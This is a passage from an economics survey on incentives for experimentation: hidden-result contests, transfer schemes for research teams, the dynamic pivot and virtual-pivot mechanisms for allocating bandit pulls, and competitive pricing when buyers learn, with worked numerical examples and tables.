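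[p₀q / (p₀q + 1 − p₀)] × [(1 − q^N) / (N(1 − q))] × λw = c.

The first factor is his belief after his own failures, and the second is his expected share.

Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 5, with a prior of 1/2, λ = 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of work.

| | Public, winner takes all | Hidden, winner takes all | Hidden, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by each laboratory without a success | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
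| Its belief when it stops | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Its expected share if it succeeds then | 1 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Chance of at least one success if the project is good | 75% | 69% | 84% |
| Expected total work | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.52 |

In the public contest, both laboratories stop at time 0.69. In the hidden equal-sharing contest, a laboratory that has failed until then believes there is a 1/6 probability that its rival has succeeded. If the rival has succeeded, the project is certainly good and a success would bring half the prize, so further work is worth 2.5 per unit. If the rival has failed too, the project is good with probability 1/5 and further work is worth exactly its cost of 1. The average value is 1.25, which exceeds the cost, so the laboratory continues.

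The principal benefits because the laboratory also continues when its rival has failed, the only case in which she still needs a success. She has to both hide results and share the prize. If she hid results but let the winner take all, a laboratory would gain nothing from further work once its rival had succeeded. If she shared the prize but announced results, sharing would encourage more work only after a success, when she no longer needs it.

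### When the hidden contest does better

The same comparison gives the exact condition for any number of contestants. At the moment when a public winner-takes-all contest would stop, an agent in the hidden contest just breaks even if all his rivals have failed. He therefore continues if and only if he would gain by continuing when at least one of them has succeeded. The hidden contest yields more experimentation exactly when

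λwL > c, where L = [(1 − q^N)/(N(1 − q)) − q^(N−1)] / (1 − q^(N−1)).

L is the agent's expected share of the prize if at least one rival has succeeded, and q is evaluated when the public contest stops. With two agents, L is 1/2 and the condition is λw/2 > c. With more agents, λw/2 > c is necessary and λw/N ≥ c is sufficient.

A small prize can make the public contest better, and a higher prior also favours it. If the prior in the example is 0.9 and the prize only 1.5, a good project succeeds with probability 78% in the public contest and 66% in the hidden one. If everyone knew the project was good, there would be no reason to hide anything.

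Halac and colleagues give an example in which the hidden contest works best with four contestants, although the number makes no difference in a public winner-takes-all contest. When λw/c lies between 2 and N, the principal may do better still by starting with a public winner-takes-all contest and switching to a hidden equal-sharing one if nobody has succeeded by a certain date. The later version, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), allows a wider range of announcements. Among contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one, it is best to share the prize equally and make an announcement only once a certain number of agents have succeeded. This result applies to symmetric equilibria and to deterministic announcement rules that treat all agents alike.

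The hidden contest leads to more work, because laboratories keep working after one of them has succeeded. In the first example, expected work rises by 0.45 and the overall probability of success by 0.045, so each additional success takes about ten units of work. Someone who weighed that work against the benefit would prefer the hidden contest only if a success was worth more than about 10, twice the prize. If the prize equals the value of a success, the public contest already reaches the first best. Hiding results is therefore mainly a way to make up for a prize that is too small, a problem Halac and colleagues think likely for medical innovations. They note that Moroni found public information optimal for a principal without a budget limit.

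The principal also needs the contestants to keep their successes secret. They will if λw/N ≥ c, because news of a success would then only make the others work harder and reduce the successful contestant's expected share of the prize. In many contests, a contestant could not prove his success without revealing the innovation.

### The contests in the laboratory

*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested a version with two players and two periods on 56 people in Anchorage. A player could draw a poker chip from a bag or take $6. The bag had a 0.8 probability of containing winning chips, and the prize was $40. Each person faced all four combinations of public or private results and winner-takes-all or shared prizes, with different proportions of winning chips.

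Which contest the theory favours depends on the share of chips in a good bag that win. If 70% win, a failure is strong evidence that the bag is bad. After two failures, a second draw in the public contest is worth only $4.82 if both players draw, while in the hidden contest with sharing it is worth $8.32 to a player who has failed. If only 25% win, the draw is worth $6.06 in the public contest and $5.86 in the hidden one, so only the public contest keeps both players drawing.

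In the experiment, keeping results private worked better than making them public under either prize rule, and sharing the prize worked best when results were private. Deck and Kimbrough conclude that a contest with hidden results and a shared prize is preferable over a wider range than the theory predicts. But participants made all their decisions before anyone drew a chip, so they never had to decide whether to continue after an actual failure.

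### Payments from losers to a winner

Prizes are less necessary if every member of the team gains from a breakthrough even without one. Hu and Zou (2025) showed in *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models* that such a team can remove free-riding with payments among its members.

In each period, n agents privately divide their time between a safe and a risky arm. An agent who spends a share a of his time on a good risky arm makes a breakthrough with probability 1 − e^(−λa). The first breakthrough is worth G to everyone, while the safe arm is worth L forever, and γ = G/L. Without a contract, the agents free-ride in the only equilibrium, and the team is no more likely than a single agent to ever make a breakthrough. With ten agents, a discount factor δ of 0.9, λ = 0.15, γ = 2 and a prior of 0.8, the team has a 29% chance of ever making a breakthrough if the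 arm is good, compared with 98% under the efficient plan.

The contract applies when exactly one agent makes the first breakthrough. Each of the others then pays him a fraction ϑ of G. If several succeed in the same period, nobody pays. The fraction is

ϑ = (1 − δ) / (δγπλn e^(−λ(n−1)α)),

where π is the current belief and α is the share of time each agent should spend on the risky arm under the efficient plan.

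Let H be what one agent gains from having a breakthrough now rather than continuing without one. If the arm is good, a little extra work by one agent benefits the n − 1 others by (n − 1)λe^(−λnα)H per unit, which he would normally ignore. Under the contract, the extra work is worth (n − 1)λe^(−λ(n−1)α)ϑG to him, because it makes him more likely to be the only winner and less likely to have to pay another agent who is. When ϑG = e^(−λα)H, the two amounts are equal and he takes the full benefit to the team into account. If the efficient plan has the agents divide their time between the arms, the formula for ϑ gives exactly this payment. If the plan has them work full time on the risky arm, a smaller payment can be enough.

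In the ten-agent example, each loser would pay about 13% of G after a breakthrough in the first period. This share rises towards 50% as failures accumulate, but a loser always keeps more than L, the value of the safe arm. Taking everything from the losers would be inefficient, because agents would work too hard to win each other's gains. When all agents follow the plan, expected payments cancel out.

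The result depends most on the assumption that a breakthrough enriches everyone. The losers can make payments only because they each gain G, and in a contest for a fixed prize they would have nothing to pay with. The team must also be able to verify who succeeded. Two agents who succeeded in the same period would get no payments, so they would do better to hide one success and share what the others paid. One payment schedule works for everyone because the agents are identical and start with the same belief. Extra time within a period brings diminishing returns, which lets Hu and Zou find an agent's best choice by comparing marginal costs and benefits. Their proof rules out gains from idling for one period and then returning to the plan. They don't separately examine an agent who idles, stays more optimistic than his colleagues and also changes his later work.

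## Dividing pulls among agents who privately learn their own arm's value

In Hu and Zou's model, a breakthrough benefits every member of the team. When agents gain only from their own projects, they compete for the chance to experiment. Suppose the funder owns a telescope that only one laboratory can use at a time. Each laboratory wants it for its own research, whose results no one else sees. In bandit terms, each agent owns an arm and privately observes its payoffs, while the principal decides whose arm to pull in each period.

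We assume for now that the principal wants to maximize the agents' total payoff. If she could see their results, she would compute a Gittins index for each arm and always pull the arm with the highest one. But only the agents have the information needed to compute these indices, and each wants her to pull his arm forever. She can still reach the first best if the agents can pay her and their arms are unrelated. Each time she pulls an agent's arm, she has to charge him for the delay this causes the other agents.

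### An example with two arms

Everyone discounts the future by a factor δ = 0.9 per period, so a payoff of 1 in every period from now on is worth 10. Agent 2's arm always yields 5. Agent 1's arm always yields 10 with probability 0.4 and always yields 0 otherwise, and agent 1 learns which after a single pull.

The best way to use agent 1's arm is to pull it once and continue only if it is good. This brings an expected discounted reward of 4 + 0.4 × 90 = 40 over an expected discounted time of 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6. The index of agent 1's arm is therefore 40/4.6, or about 8.7, and the index of agent 2's arm is 5. The principal should try agent 1's arm first, even though its expected yield in the first period is only 4. If it turns out to be bad, she should switch to agent 2's arm for good. The total value of this plan is

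4 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50) = 67,

compared with 50 if she never tried agent 1's arm.

She can't carry out the plan just by asking the agents what their arms yield. If they can misreport without penalty, agent 1 will say that his arm yields 10 whatever he has seen, and agent 2 will say that his yields 20.

### Paying agents for each other's rewards

Parkes made an early proposal in *Optimal Coordinated Learning Among Self-Interested Agents in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a talk abstract. A central arbitrator uses the agents' bids to choose an arm in each period. It also occasionally samples arms, and uses these samples with the optimal learning policy to set payments that make honest reporting an equilibrium.

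Cavallo, Parkes and Singh worked out the payments for a wider class of problems in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (2012, first presented in 2006). One of their examples is a taxi dispatcher who relies on drivers to report their locations. They start from a scheme by Theodore Groves, in which the planner pays each agent in each period whatever the other agents report earning. Each agent's income then equals the earnings of the whole group, so he wants the same decisions as the planner and has no reason to mislead her.

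With n agents, this scheme costs the planner n − 1 times the total value of the plan. In the example, the arms produce 67 in total, but each of the two agents would end up with 67, so the planner would have to add another 67.

The planner can recover the money by charging the agents, provided that no agent can influence his own charge. In a version by Cavallo and colleagues, she charges each agent the others' expected earnings under the plan, calculated at the start. Agent 1 pays 2.7 per period and agent 2 pays 4. On average, each agent keeps what his own arm earns and the planner breaks even.

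Their version for bandits lets the agents compute their own indices, which saves the planner most of the computation. But an agent who helps compute the plan could also influence a charge based on it, so his charge has to come from a plan in which he played no part. It equals what the others would have earned if he had never been there. The planner estimates this by simulating pulls of the other agents' arms. In the example, the expected charges are 5 per period for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2, which leaves the agents with 17 and 27 on average and the planner with 23.

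Charges based on the starting point can become unfair later. Cavallo and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 will earn either 0 in every period or 1 in every period, with equal probability, while agent 2 always earns 0.4. Agent 2 receives agent 1's actual reward and pays that reward's expected value, 0.5. If agent 1's reward turns out to be 0, agent 2 loses 0.1 in every period and would like to leave. Agents who are willing to join at the start may therefore not be willing to stay. When little is known about the arms at first, the simulated charge may be little better than a random guess at the charge that later information would produce.

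Updating the charges as information arrives, which seems the obvious remedy, can bring back the incentive to lie. An agent's reports influence which arms the planner pulls and so affect the other agents. He might be able to lower his own charge by steering them into a position where they lose little from his presence.

### A round of the dynamic pivot mechanism

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, solved this problem by making each agent pay for the effect of the current decision on the others. Let W be the largest total value that the principal can achieve from now on, given what the agents currently know. Let W₋ᵢ be the largest value she could achieve if agent i and his arm did not exist. The difference,

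Mᵢ = W − W₋ᵢ,

is agent i's marginal contribution. In the example, the group could earn 50 without agent 1 and 40 without agent 2, so their marginal contributions are 17 and 27. The mechanism sets payments so that each agent's expected future payoff always equals his current marginal contribution.

With one arm per agent, a round has four steps:

1. Each agent reports his current belief about his arm, including what he has learned from earlier pulls.
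2. The principal computes the Gittins index of each arm from its owner's report.
3. She pulls the arm with the highest index, and its owner keeps the payoff.
4. The owner, agent i, pays her (1 − δ)W₋ᵢ. The other agents pay nothing.

The payment equals what the other agents lose by waiting one period while agent i pulls his arm. Without him, they could start their best plan now, and it would be worth W₋ᵢ. Starting one period later lowers the plan's present value to δW₋ᵢ. The plan does not change, because the other arms stay as they are while their owners wait and agent i's pull reveals nothing about them. The others therefore lose (1 − δ)W₋ᵢ.

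An agent who doesn't get the pull owes nothing, because he doesn't delay anyone else. If he left, the same arm would still have the highest index, and the principal would still pull it.

Bergemann and Välimäki also apply this reasoning to one-off tasks that compete for a shared facility. If three tasks are worth 10, 8 and 6 and δ is 0.9, the owner of the most valuable task goes first and delays the other two by one period, so he pays 0.1 × (8 + 0.9 × 6) = 1.34. This is less than the 8 he would pay in an auction for a single slot, because the owner of the second task still gets his turn.

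In the example with two arms, agent 1 pays 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the first pull.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period, on average | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Each later period if agent 1's arm is good | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each later period if agent 1's arm is bad | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Expected discounted total | 17 | 27 | 23 |

Agent 2 pays nothing once agent 1's arm turns out to be bad, because nobody else wants the pulls. The totals match the average results of the earlier bandit scheme, but no agent has to keep paying for a rival's failed arm.

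Agent 1 pays 5 for a pull that he expects to yield only 4. He accepts because the pull may show that his arm is good, and then he can keep buying pulls worth 10 for 5 each. But 60% of the time he loses the whole 5. A laboratory without money of its own could not take part on these terms, just as it could not buy a project from the funder in the models of hidden effort.

The price does not depend on the winner's own information and stays constant while the same agent keeps winning. With two agents, it equals the current expected yield of the rival's arm, but with more than two it can be higher. Suppose a third agent arrives with an arm that always yields 9. His index is above 8.7, so he wins and pays 0.1 × 67 = 6.7 per period. Neither of the other arms has a current expected yield above 5, but together they are worth more than that because the principal could try agent 1's arm and fall back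 on agent 2's.

### Why honest reports are best

To see why the agents tell the truth, suppose that everyone will report honestly from the next period on. Agent i then expects a future payoff equal to his marginal contribution as of that period, and we need to check whether he could gain by lying now. Let W′ and W′₋ᵢ be next period's values of W and W₋ᵢ, and let vᵢ be the expected payoff from pulling his arm now.

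If the principal pulls his arm, he gets vᵢ and pays (1 − δ)W₋ᵢ. His prospects from the next period on are worth δ(E[W′] − W₋ᵢ), because the pull leaves the others' position unchanged. His total is

vᵢ + δE[W′] − W₋ᵢ.

If his report leads her to pull another arm, it will be the one with the highest index among the others. Call its owner j. Agent i gets nothing now, and his prospects are worth δE[W′ − W′₋ᵢ]. But pulling j's arm is also what the principal would do if agent i did not exist, so W₋ᵢ = vⱼ + δE[W′₋ᵢ]. Agent i's total can therefore be written as

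vⱼ + δE[W′] − W₋ᵢ.

In both cases, the agent gets the total value that follows from the principal's decision, minus an amount that his current report cannot change. He therefore wants her to make the decision with the highest total value, which she will do if he tells the truth, so he never gains from a single lie. Because payoffs are discounted and bounded, this implies that he cannot gain from any longer series of lies either.

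Suppose agent 2 exaggerates for one period and claims that his arm yields 9. He wins the pull, pays 0.1 × 40 = 4 and nets 1. If he then reports truthfully, his total is 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3, whereas he would have received 27 by being honest from the start. His loss of 1.7 equals the group's loss from starting the trial of agent 1's arm a period late. Agent 1 has no reason to hide a failure either, because he would then pay 5 per period for pulls that yield nothing.

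The same proof works outside bandits if the payment covers all the effects of a decision on the others. The general payment is W₋ᵢ minus the sum of what the others get now under the actual decision and the discounted value of their best plan afterwards. If an agent's report leaves the others in a worse position, he therefore pays for their loss. This lets the principal update the charges every period without giving him a reason to manipulate them.

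Reporting honestly is best for an agent whatever the others currently know and whatever anyone has reported before, as long as the others are honest from now on. He can still regret a report later, since agent 1 would not have bought a pull if he had known his arm was bad. Bergemann and Välimäki therefore call the property periodic ex post incentive compatibility. The agents are also willing to stay after every history, because a marginal contribution is never negative.

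Other payment schedules with the same expected present value can give the same incentives, for example by collecting the money later. Bergemann and Välimäki show that only the pivot payments keep agents honest and willing to participate after every history while ensuring that an agent who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything. Their proof requires a wide range of possible preferences, including those of an agent who wants one particular decision now and cares about nothing afterwards. If the principal charged less now and more later, such an agent could get that decision at the lower price and leave before the later charge.

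### Why an ordinary auction can fail

Auctioning each pull would be simpler. With one-off tasks like the three above, an ascending auction in each period gives the efficient order and the same prices as the pivot mechanism. However, the *Supplement to "The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism"* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) shows that this can fail if one agent has more than one task.

Suppose agent A can earn 6 from the facility in every period, while agent B has a single task worth 5. Both values are known. The facility should always go to A, for a total value of 60. If B went first, the total would be 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59.

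In an auction, B would bid up to 5 in every period, because he would never win and so would gain nothing by waiting. A would have to pay 5 each time and would gain only 10 in total. If A let B win once, B would finish his task and leave, and A could then use the facility for free. That would be worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 to A, so he lets B win. The auction is efficient only if A's value is at least 5/(1 − δ) = 50 per period.

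The pivot mechanism charges A only for delaying B by one period, which costs 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A then gains 5.5 per period, or 55 in total, and prefers to keep the facility. In the auction, A gives up a period to remove a competitor and lower the prices he will pay later, which helps him but creates no value for the group.

### A principal who wants revenue

So far the principal has cared about total value, and the 23 she collected was a by-product. If she wants as much money as possible, she may prefer to divide the pulls less efficiently. Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh found the best mechanism for such a principal, under certain conditions, in *An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes* (2010). The published version, *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual-Pivot Mechanism* (2013), extends the result beyond bandits.

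The main example is a search engine that sells advertising space. An advertiser knows its profit per sale, θ, from the start, but it must show its advertisement to learn how often people buy. The search engine sees neither the profit nor the sales. The expected value of a display is θ multiplied by the estimated probability of a sale.

Every display that the seller gives an advertiser with a modest θ adds to the information rent of those with a higher θ, who could claim to be like him. To take this into account, she replaces θ with the virtual type

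θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ),

where F is the distribution of θ and f is its density. The fraction compares the share of agents with higher types, who would benefit from the concession, with how common type θ is. The virtual index is the Gittins index computed with the virtual type in place of θ. In each period, the seller gives the pull to the agent with the highest virtual index, as long as it is positive.

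A variation on the two-arm example shows how this affects exploration. Suppose agent 1's arm yields θ if it is good, and θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. Agent 1 knows θ, but the principal does not. The arm is still good with probability 0.4, and nobody knows at first whether it is. The principal knows that agent 2's arm yields 5 and can charge him all of it, so she earns 5 from any pull she doesn't sell to agent 1.

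The index of agent 1's arm is now 0.87θ, so trying the arm is efficient whenever θ is above 5.75. Agent 1's virtual type is θ − (20 − θ) = 2θ − 20, so a principal who wants revenue will try the arm only if 0.87 × (2θ − 20) is at least 5, which requires θ to be at least 12.9.

| | Efficient rule | Revenue-maximising rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest θ at which the principal tries the arm | 5.75 | 12.9 |
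| Chance that she tries it | 71% | 36% |
| Expected total value | 70.3 | 65.2 |
| Agent 1's expected payoff | 20.3 | 5.1 |
| Principal's expected revenue | 50 | 60.2 |

The principal halves the chance of a trial. This lowers total value by 5.1 but reduces agent 1's information rent by 15.2, so the principal's revenue rises by 10.1. The agent in the original example, whose θ was 10, never gets a pull under this rule, although a trial of his arm would add 17 to total value.

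### Fees, weights and later discoveries

Kakade and colleagues turn the virtual index into a mechanism. Each agent first reports θ, pays an up-front fee and receives a weight α, equal to his virtual type divided by θ. The seller then runs a pivot mechanism in which she multiplies each agent's payoffs by his weight. The agent who gets the pull pays the weighted loss that the delay causes the others, divided by his own weight. An agent who reports a higher θ therefore pays a larger fee but gets pulls sooner and at a lower price.

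In the variation above, an agent with θ = 20 would pay a fee of 28.5 and then 5 per pull. An agent with θ = 16 would pay 20.8 and then 6.67 per pull. At the cutoff of 12.9, there would be no fee and the price would be 11.20 per pull. The principal could earn just as much here by charging everyone 11.20 per pull, because one pull reveals whether the arm is good. The menu is more useful when agents learn gradually, because an agent with a high θ can pay a larger fee for a lower price per pull, which makes it worthwhile for him to continue through more failures.

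The fee has to be just large enough to make reporting θ truthfully the agent's best choice. The proof relies on the fact that if an agent reports a higher θ and everything else stays the same, each of his pulls comes no later than it would have otherwise. Earlier pulls are worth more to an agent with a higher θ, so the seller can set fees that lead each agent to choose the weight meant for him. This requires some regularity conditions, in particular that (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) falls as θ rises.

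The agents earn no rent from what they learn later. Kakade and colleagues prove that the seller's revenue is the same as if she could observe all the agents' experience and only θ were private. An agent pays the fee before he knows what the pulls will reveal, so the seller can charge him in advance for what he expects to gain from that information. A search engine that can commit to long-term contracts would therefore earn nothing extra from tracking sales on its advertisers' websites.

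The distortion caused by θ is permanent because θ affects the value of every pull. Kakade and colleagues contrast this with a model by Battaglini, in which a buyer's initial type gradually loses its influence and the seller's allocation converges to the efficient one.

### When initial and later information cannot be separated

These results require what Kakade and colleagues call a separable environment. What an agent knows at the start must not help predict what he will learn later, and it must enter his payoff either by multiplying the effect of his later experience or by adding to it. In the variation, agent 1 may privately know how much a success is worth but must not know more than the principal about the odds of a success. The pivot mechanism, by contrast, works whatever an agent privately knows about his own arm.

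Kakade and colleagues show how the result can fail. Suppose a buyer has some idea today of what a single item is worth to him and will learn its exact value tomorrow. If the seller could also see that value tomorrow, she would charge exactly that and take the whole surplus. Otherwise, she has to sell whatever the value turns out to be to create the whole surplus, and every buyer will then pick the contract with the lowest expected payment, so she can get no more than the most pessimistic buyer expects the item to be worth.

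The other example has no such correlation, but the initial type enters the payoff in two ways. A buyer's type s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The item is worth either s + c or s multiplied by k, with equal probability, and only the buyer learns which. Take c = 2 and k = 10. A seller who could see which case had occurred would always sell in the additive case, and in the multiplicative case only if s was at least 1/2. If she uses this rule without seeing the case, a buyer with s = 1/2 can claim that s = 0 and then also lie about the case. He then gets the item only when it is worth 5, whereas lying only about s would get it for him only when it is worth 2.5, for the same expected payment. The two lies together gain him 1.25 compared with telling the truth. A check for single lies about the initial type, like the one sellers use for one-off auctions, would not detect this.

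### How much the principal has to promise

Bergemann and Välimäki point out that a principal who wants to maximise total value has to commit only to the payments she has announced for the current period. The plan that maximises total value remains the best plan after any history, so she never wants to depart from it.

A principal who wants revenue has to commit fully at the start. In the variation, if agent 1 turns down a price of 11.20, the principal learns that his θ is below 12.9. If she could then make one new offer, she would cut the price to about 8.10. If agent 1 expected this cut, he would refuse the higher price even with a θ of 20, because waiting one period would be worth 38.5 to him and buying at once only 28.5. She can earn the 60.2 in the table only if agent 1 believes that she will never lower the price, even when a lower price would allow trials that benefit both of them.

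### Keeping the money among the agents

The pivot mechanism never runs a deficit, but it takes money from the agents. In the original example, they keep only 44 of the 67 they produce. Laboratories that jointly owned a telescope would probably prefer not to give a third of its value to an outsider. The outsider cannot simply return the money, because if agent 2's refund depended on agent 1's payment, for instance, agent 2 would have a reason to make agent 1 pay more.

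In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2013) constructed an efficient mechanism that balances the budget. When an agent's report changes the others' expected future payoffs, they pay the agent for any gain, and the agent compensates them for any loss. Suppose both agents in the example know at the start that agent 1's arm is good with probability 0.4 and that agent 2's yields 5. After the trial, but before agent 1 reports the result, agent 2's expected future payoff is 0.6 × 50 = 30. If agent 1 reports a good arm, this falls to 0, so agent 1 pays 30 to agent 2. If agent 1 reports a bad arm, it rises to 50, so agent 2 pays 20 to agent 1.

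Agent 1 then does best by being honest. With a good arm, he gets 100 − 30 = 70 by saying so and 20 by denying it. With a bad arm, he gets 20 by admitting it and loses 30 by hiding it. Agent 2 ends up with 30 in either case. Before the trial, the expected payoffs are 40 for agent 1 and 27 for agent 2, which add up to the full 67.

Honesty has a weaker guarantee here than in the pivot mechanism, because it is best on average over what the other agents may know but not necessarily in every case. An agent may also owe more after some reports than he can expect to gain by staying, although this does not happen in the example. According to Bergemann and Välimäki, Athey and Segal can secure participation if the agents are patient and their types follow a process whose starting point eventually stops mattering. This condition suits a firm whose costs fluctuate from year to year, but not a bandit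 arm with a fixed quality, because a research line that a laboratory has found to be worthless will stay worthless.

Athey and Segal's framework also allows for hidden actions. In the models of Bergemann and Välimäki and of Kakade and colleagues, the principal controls the pulls, so an agent can misreport his results but cannot idle.

### When one arm is informative about another

All these mechanisms assume that the agents' information is independent, and the pivot payment depends on this assumption. If laboratory 1's results also revealed something about laboratory 2's research line, a pull by laboratory 1 would give laboratory 2 useful information as well as delaying it, so the delay cost would overstate the harm. The Gittins index also might not identify the best arm.

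The more serious problem is that laboratory 1's report would now affect the price it pays. Suppose both lines rest on the same hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, laboratory 1's line yields 10 per period and laboratory 2's yields 8. If it is false, neither yields anything. After some private results, laboratory 1 believes the hypothesis is true with probability 0.6. If it reports 0.6, the principal values laboratory 2's line at 4.8 per period and charges laboratory 1 that amount. If it reports 0.5 instead, she lowers her estimates for both lines. Laboratory 1 still comes first but pays only 4.

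## Sellers who set prices to be tried

The pivot mechanism needs a principal who computes an index for every arm and sets the charges. Most markets have no such principal. When a clinic chooses between a new diagnostic kit and an established one, for example, the manufacturers own the arms and the clinic decides which to pull. The clinic chooses by looking at the two prices, which the manufacturers set knowing that it will learn from what it buys.

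*Learning and Strategic Pricing* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 1996) studies a single buyer who buys from competing sellers over time and can learn what a product is worth to her only by buying it. If prices were fixed, she would face an ordinary bandit problem, but the sellers set new prices in every period and so decide how much it costs her to experiment. Bergemann and Välimäki found that every Markov perfect equilibrium is efficient. Although nobody is aiming for efficiency, the buyer tries the same products in the same order as a planner would have her try them.

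### A seller who pays for the trial

Suppose the clinic needs one kit in each of two periods and nobody discounts future payoffs. Kits cost nothing to make. Seller A's new kit is worth 10 per period to the clinic with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. After one purchase, the clinic and both sellers know which. Seller B's established kit is worth 5 per period.

The second period is ordinary price competition. The seller of the better kit wins and charges the difference between the two values, because the other seller cannot charge less than zero.

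| Second period | Seller A earns | Seller B earns | Clinic keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kit tried and good | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| New kit tried and bad | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| New kit not tried | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The information from a trial raises A's expected second-period profit from 0 to 2 and B's from 1 to 3, but it lowers the clinic's expected payoff in that period from 4 to 2. The clinic always gets the value of the second-best kit, because the losing seller could offer that much. If nobody has tried the new kit, the second-best kit is worth 4. After a trial, it is worth 5 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, which averages 2.

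B would earn 2 more in the second period if A made the sale in the first, so B sets a first-period price of 2. At that price, buying from B gives the clinic 5 − 2 + 4 = 7 over the two periods. Buying from A at price p gives it 4 − p + 2, so A has to set p = −1 to match B's offer. A pays the clinic 1 to take the new kit because A expects to earn 2 later.

| | Clinic | Seller A | Seller B | Total |
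|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Second period, on average | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Both periods | 7 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Both periods, if a purchase taught nothing | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The trial costs 1 in current value, since the new kit is worth 4 on average and the established one 5. Seller A pays this cost. But the last row shows that the clinic is also worse off than it would be if nobody could learn anything, because B would then charge 1 instead of 2 in the first period and neither seller could later exploit a clear lead in quality. The sellers receive all of the gain from learning and a little more.

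Prices below cost do not last in this example. A new seller whose kit turned out well would raise its price from −1 to 5. Without that later profit, A would have no reason to finance the trial, though the increase may look like a trap for the customer. Bergemann and Välimäki conclude that efficient experimentation requires the parties to trade the gains from learning across time in this way.

### Why the price looks myopic

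A's first price of −1 is the current expected value of its kit minus that of its rival's, 4 − 5. A seller that ignored learning would calculate the same number but would refuse to sell at a loss. Bergemann and Välimäki call the rule "seemingly myopic".

The future drops out because B gains whatever the clinic loses from a trial. Kehoe, Larsen and Pastorino (2017), in *Dynamic Competition in the Era of Big Data*, show this in a discrete-time version of the model. In equilibrium, the buyer is indifferent between the two offers. If we require the losing seller to be willing to sell at the price it asks, it is also indifferent between selling and not selling. The joint payoff of the buyer and the losing seller is therefore the same whoever makes the sale. In the example, the clinic and B together get 5 in every row of the second-period table. A has to compensate the clinic only for today's difference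 in value, because B's higher price already offsets the clinic's loss from learning.

The outcome is efficient for the same reason. The clinic and B together get 10 over the two periods, the same as they would without A. A gets the rest of the total value, so it wants to make the sale exactly when a trial raises that total.

Other equilibria divide the money differently. B does not expect to sell in the first period, so it could ask for as little as 1, and A would then have to pay the clinic 2. The clinic still tries the new kit, because B would want to make the first sale only at a price of 2 or more, and A could profitably undercut any such price.

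With an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.9 instead of two periods, the seemingly myopic rule gives expected payoffs of 17 to A, 27 to B and 23 to the buyer. The dynamic pivot mechanism gave the two agents and the principal the same payoffs for the same arms, so competition between two sellers reproduces them without a mechanism.

### Where one buyer is not enough for efficiency

The match with the pivot mechanism may not hold with more sellers. Kehoe and colleagues construct a case with three sellers, each with one product, in which the equilibrium is inefficient. The third-best seller may care which of the other two makes the sale, for example because a sale by the second-best seller would improve its own chances later. It might even be willing to pay the best seller to stand aside, but it cannot act on this preference because its price only lets it compete for the sale itself.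 Bergemann and Välimäki (2006), *Dynamic price competition*, reaches a more positive result for one buyer facing many sellers, where the surplus from a trade depends on past purchases. With an infinite horizon and a stationary environment, an efficient equilibrium exists in which each seller earns its marginal contribution. A planner could count on that outcome only if the parties played that equilibrium.

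Two sellers can also fail if one of them can choose how much the buyer learns. Suppose A's kit is good with probability 0.6, so it is worth 6 on average, while B's is still worth 5. A's ordinary version teaches the clinic nothing in the first period. A more revealing version would show at once whether the kit is good, but it is worth 1 less during the test. Total value would be 5 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 13 with the revealing version, compared with 12 for selling the ordinary version twice.

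A still sells the ordinary version, which earns it 2 over the two periods. The revealing version would earn it only 1, because a bad result would send the clinic to B. B would gain 2 from the test but cannot pay A to run it. Kehoe and colleagues show that a seller can also make the opposite error, pushing a very informative product because an ordinary failure of a less informative one would drive the customer away.

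Sellers may also have less reason to subsidise a first purchase if it teaches the buyer about the rival product too. *Information Spillovers in Experience Goods Competition* (Chen, Stanton and Thomas, 2024) finds that firms then initially compete only for the difference between what they will later earn from repeat customers and from customers who switch to them. They can profit from the start, even if their products look identical before anyone has tried them.

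All these prices are personal and depend on what the sellers know about the buyer's experience. To study the effects of such pricing, Kehoe and colleagues estimated consumers' tastes from eBay purchases of Apple and Samsung phones and tablets by more than 764,100 buyers between 2014 and 2017. In their simulations, most consumers gained from personalised prices, and consumers as a group gained more than the firms lost. Consumers who were already fairly sure which brand suited them paid more and were worse off. These gains and losses are relative to uniform prices, so they do not contradict the example, where the clinic lost relative to a market without learning. The simulations also rely on a model of personalised prices, which the two firms were not actually charging.

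Outside such data-rich markets, the hardest assumption to defend is that everyone learns the same thing. *When Trade Produces Knowledge* (2026) gives the seller and the buyer separate private estimates. A trade that would teach them both happens only if their estimates are compatible. A seller who extracts too much today also loses the buyer's trust, which makes the buyer less willing to accept later offers.

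### When other buyers learn too

With one buyer, everyone affected by a trial has a say in the price, but this is no longer true when other buyers can learn from the result. In *Experimentation in Markets*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2000) study a new product of unknown quality that competes with an established one, where all buyers observe how the new product performs. They found too much experimentation in a single market with competing sellers, whereas such spillovers led to too little in the models of free-riding laboratories.

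A small extension of the example shows how the sign can change. The new kit is again good with probability 0.4, but the established kit is now worth 7. A second clinic enters the market in the second period, and the new kit is either good for both clinics or bad for both. Only the first clinic can try it in the first period, and doing so gives up 7 − 4 = 3 in current value.

| Effect of the trial's information on second-period payoffs | |
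|---|---|
| Seller A | +2.4 |
| Seller B | +2.4 |
| First clinic | −1.2 |
| Second clinic | −1.2 |
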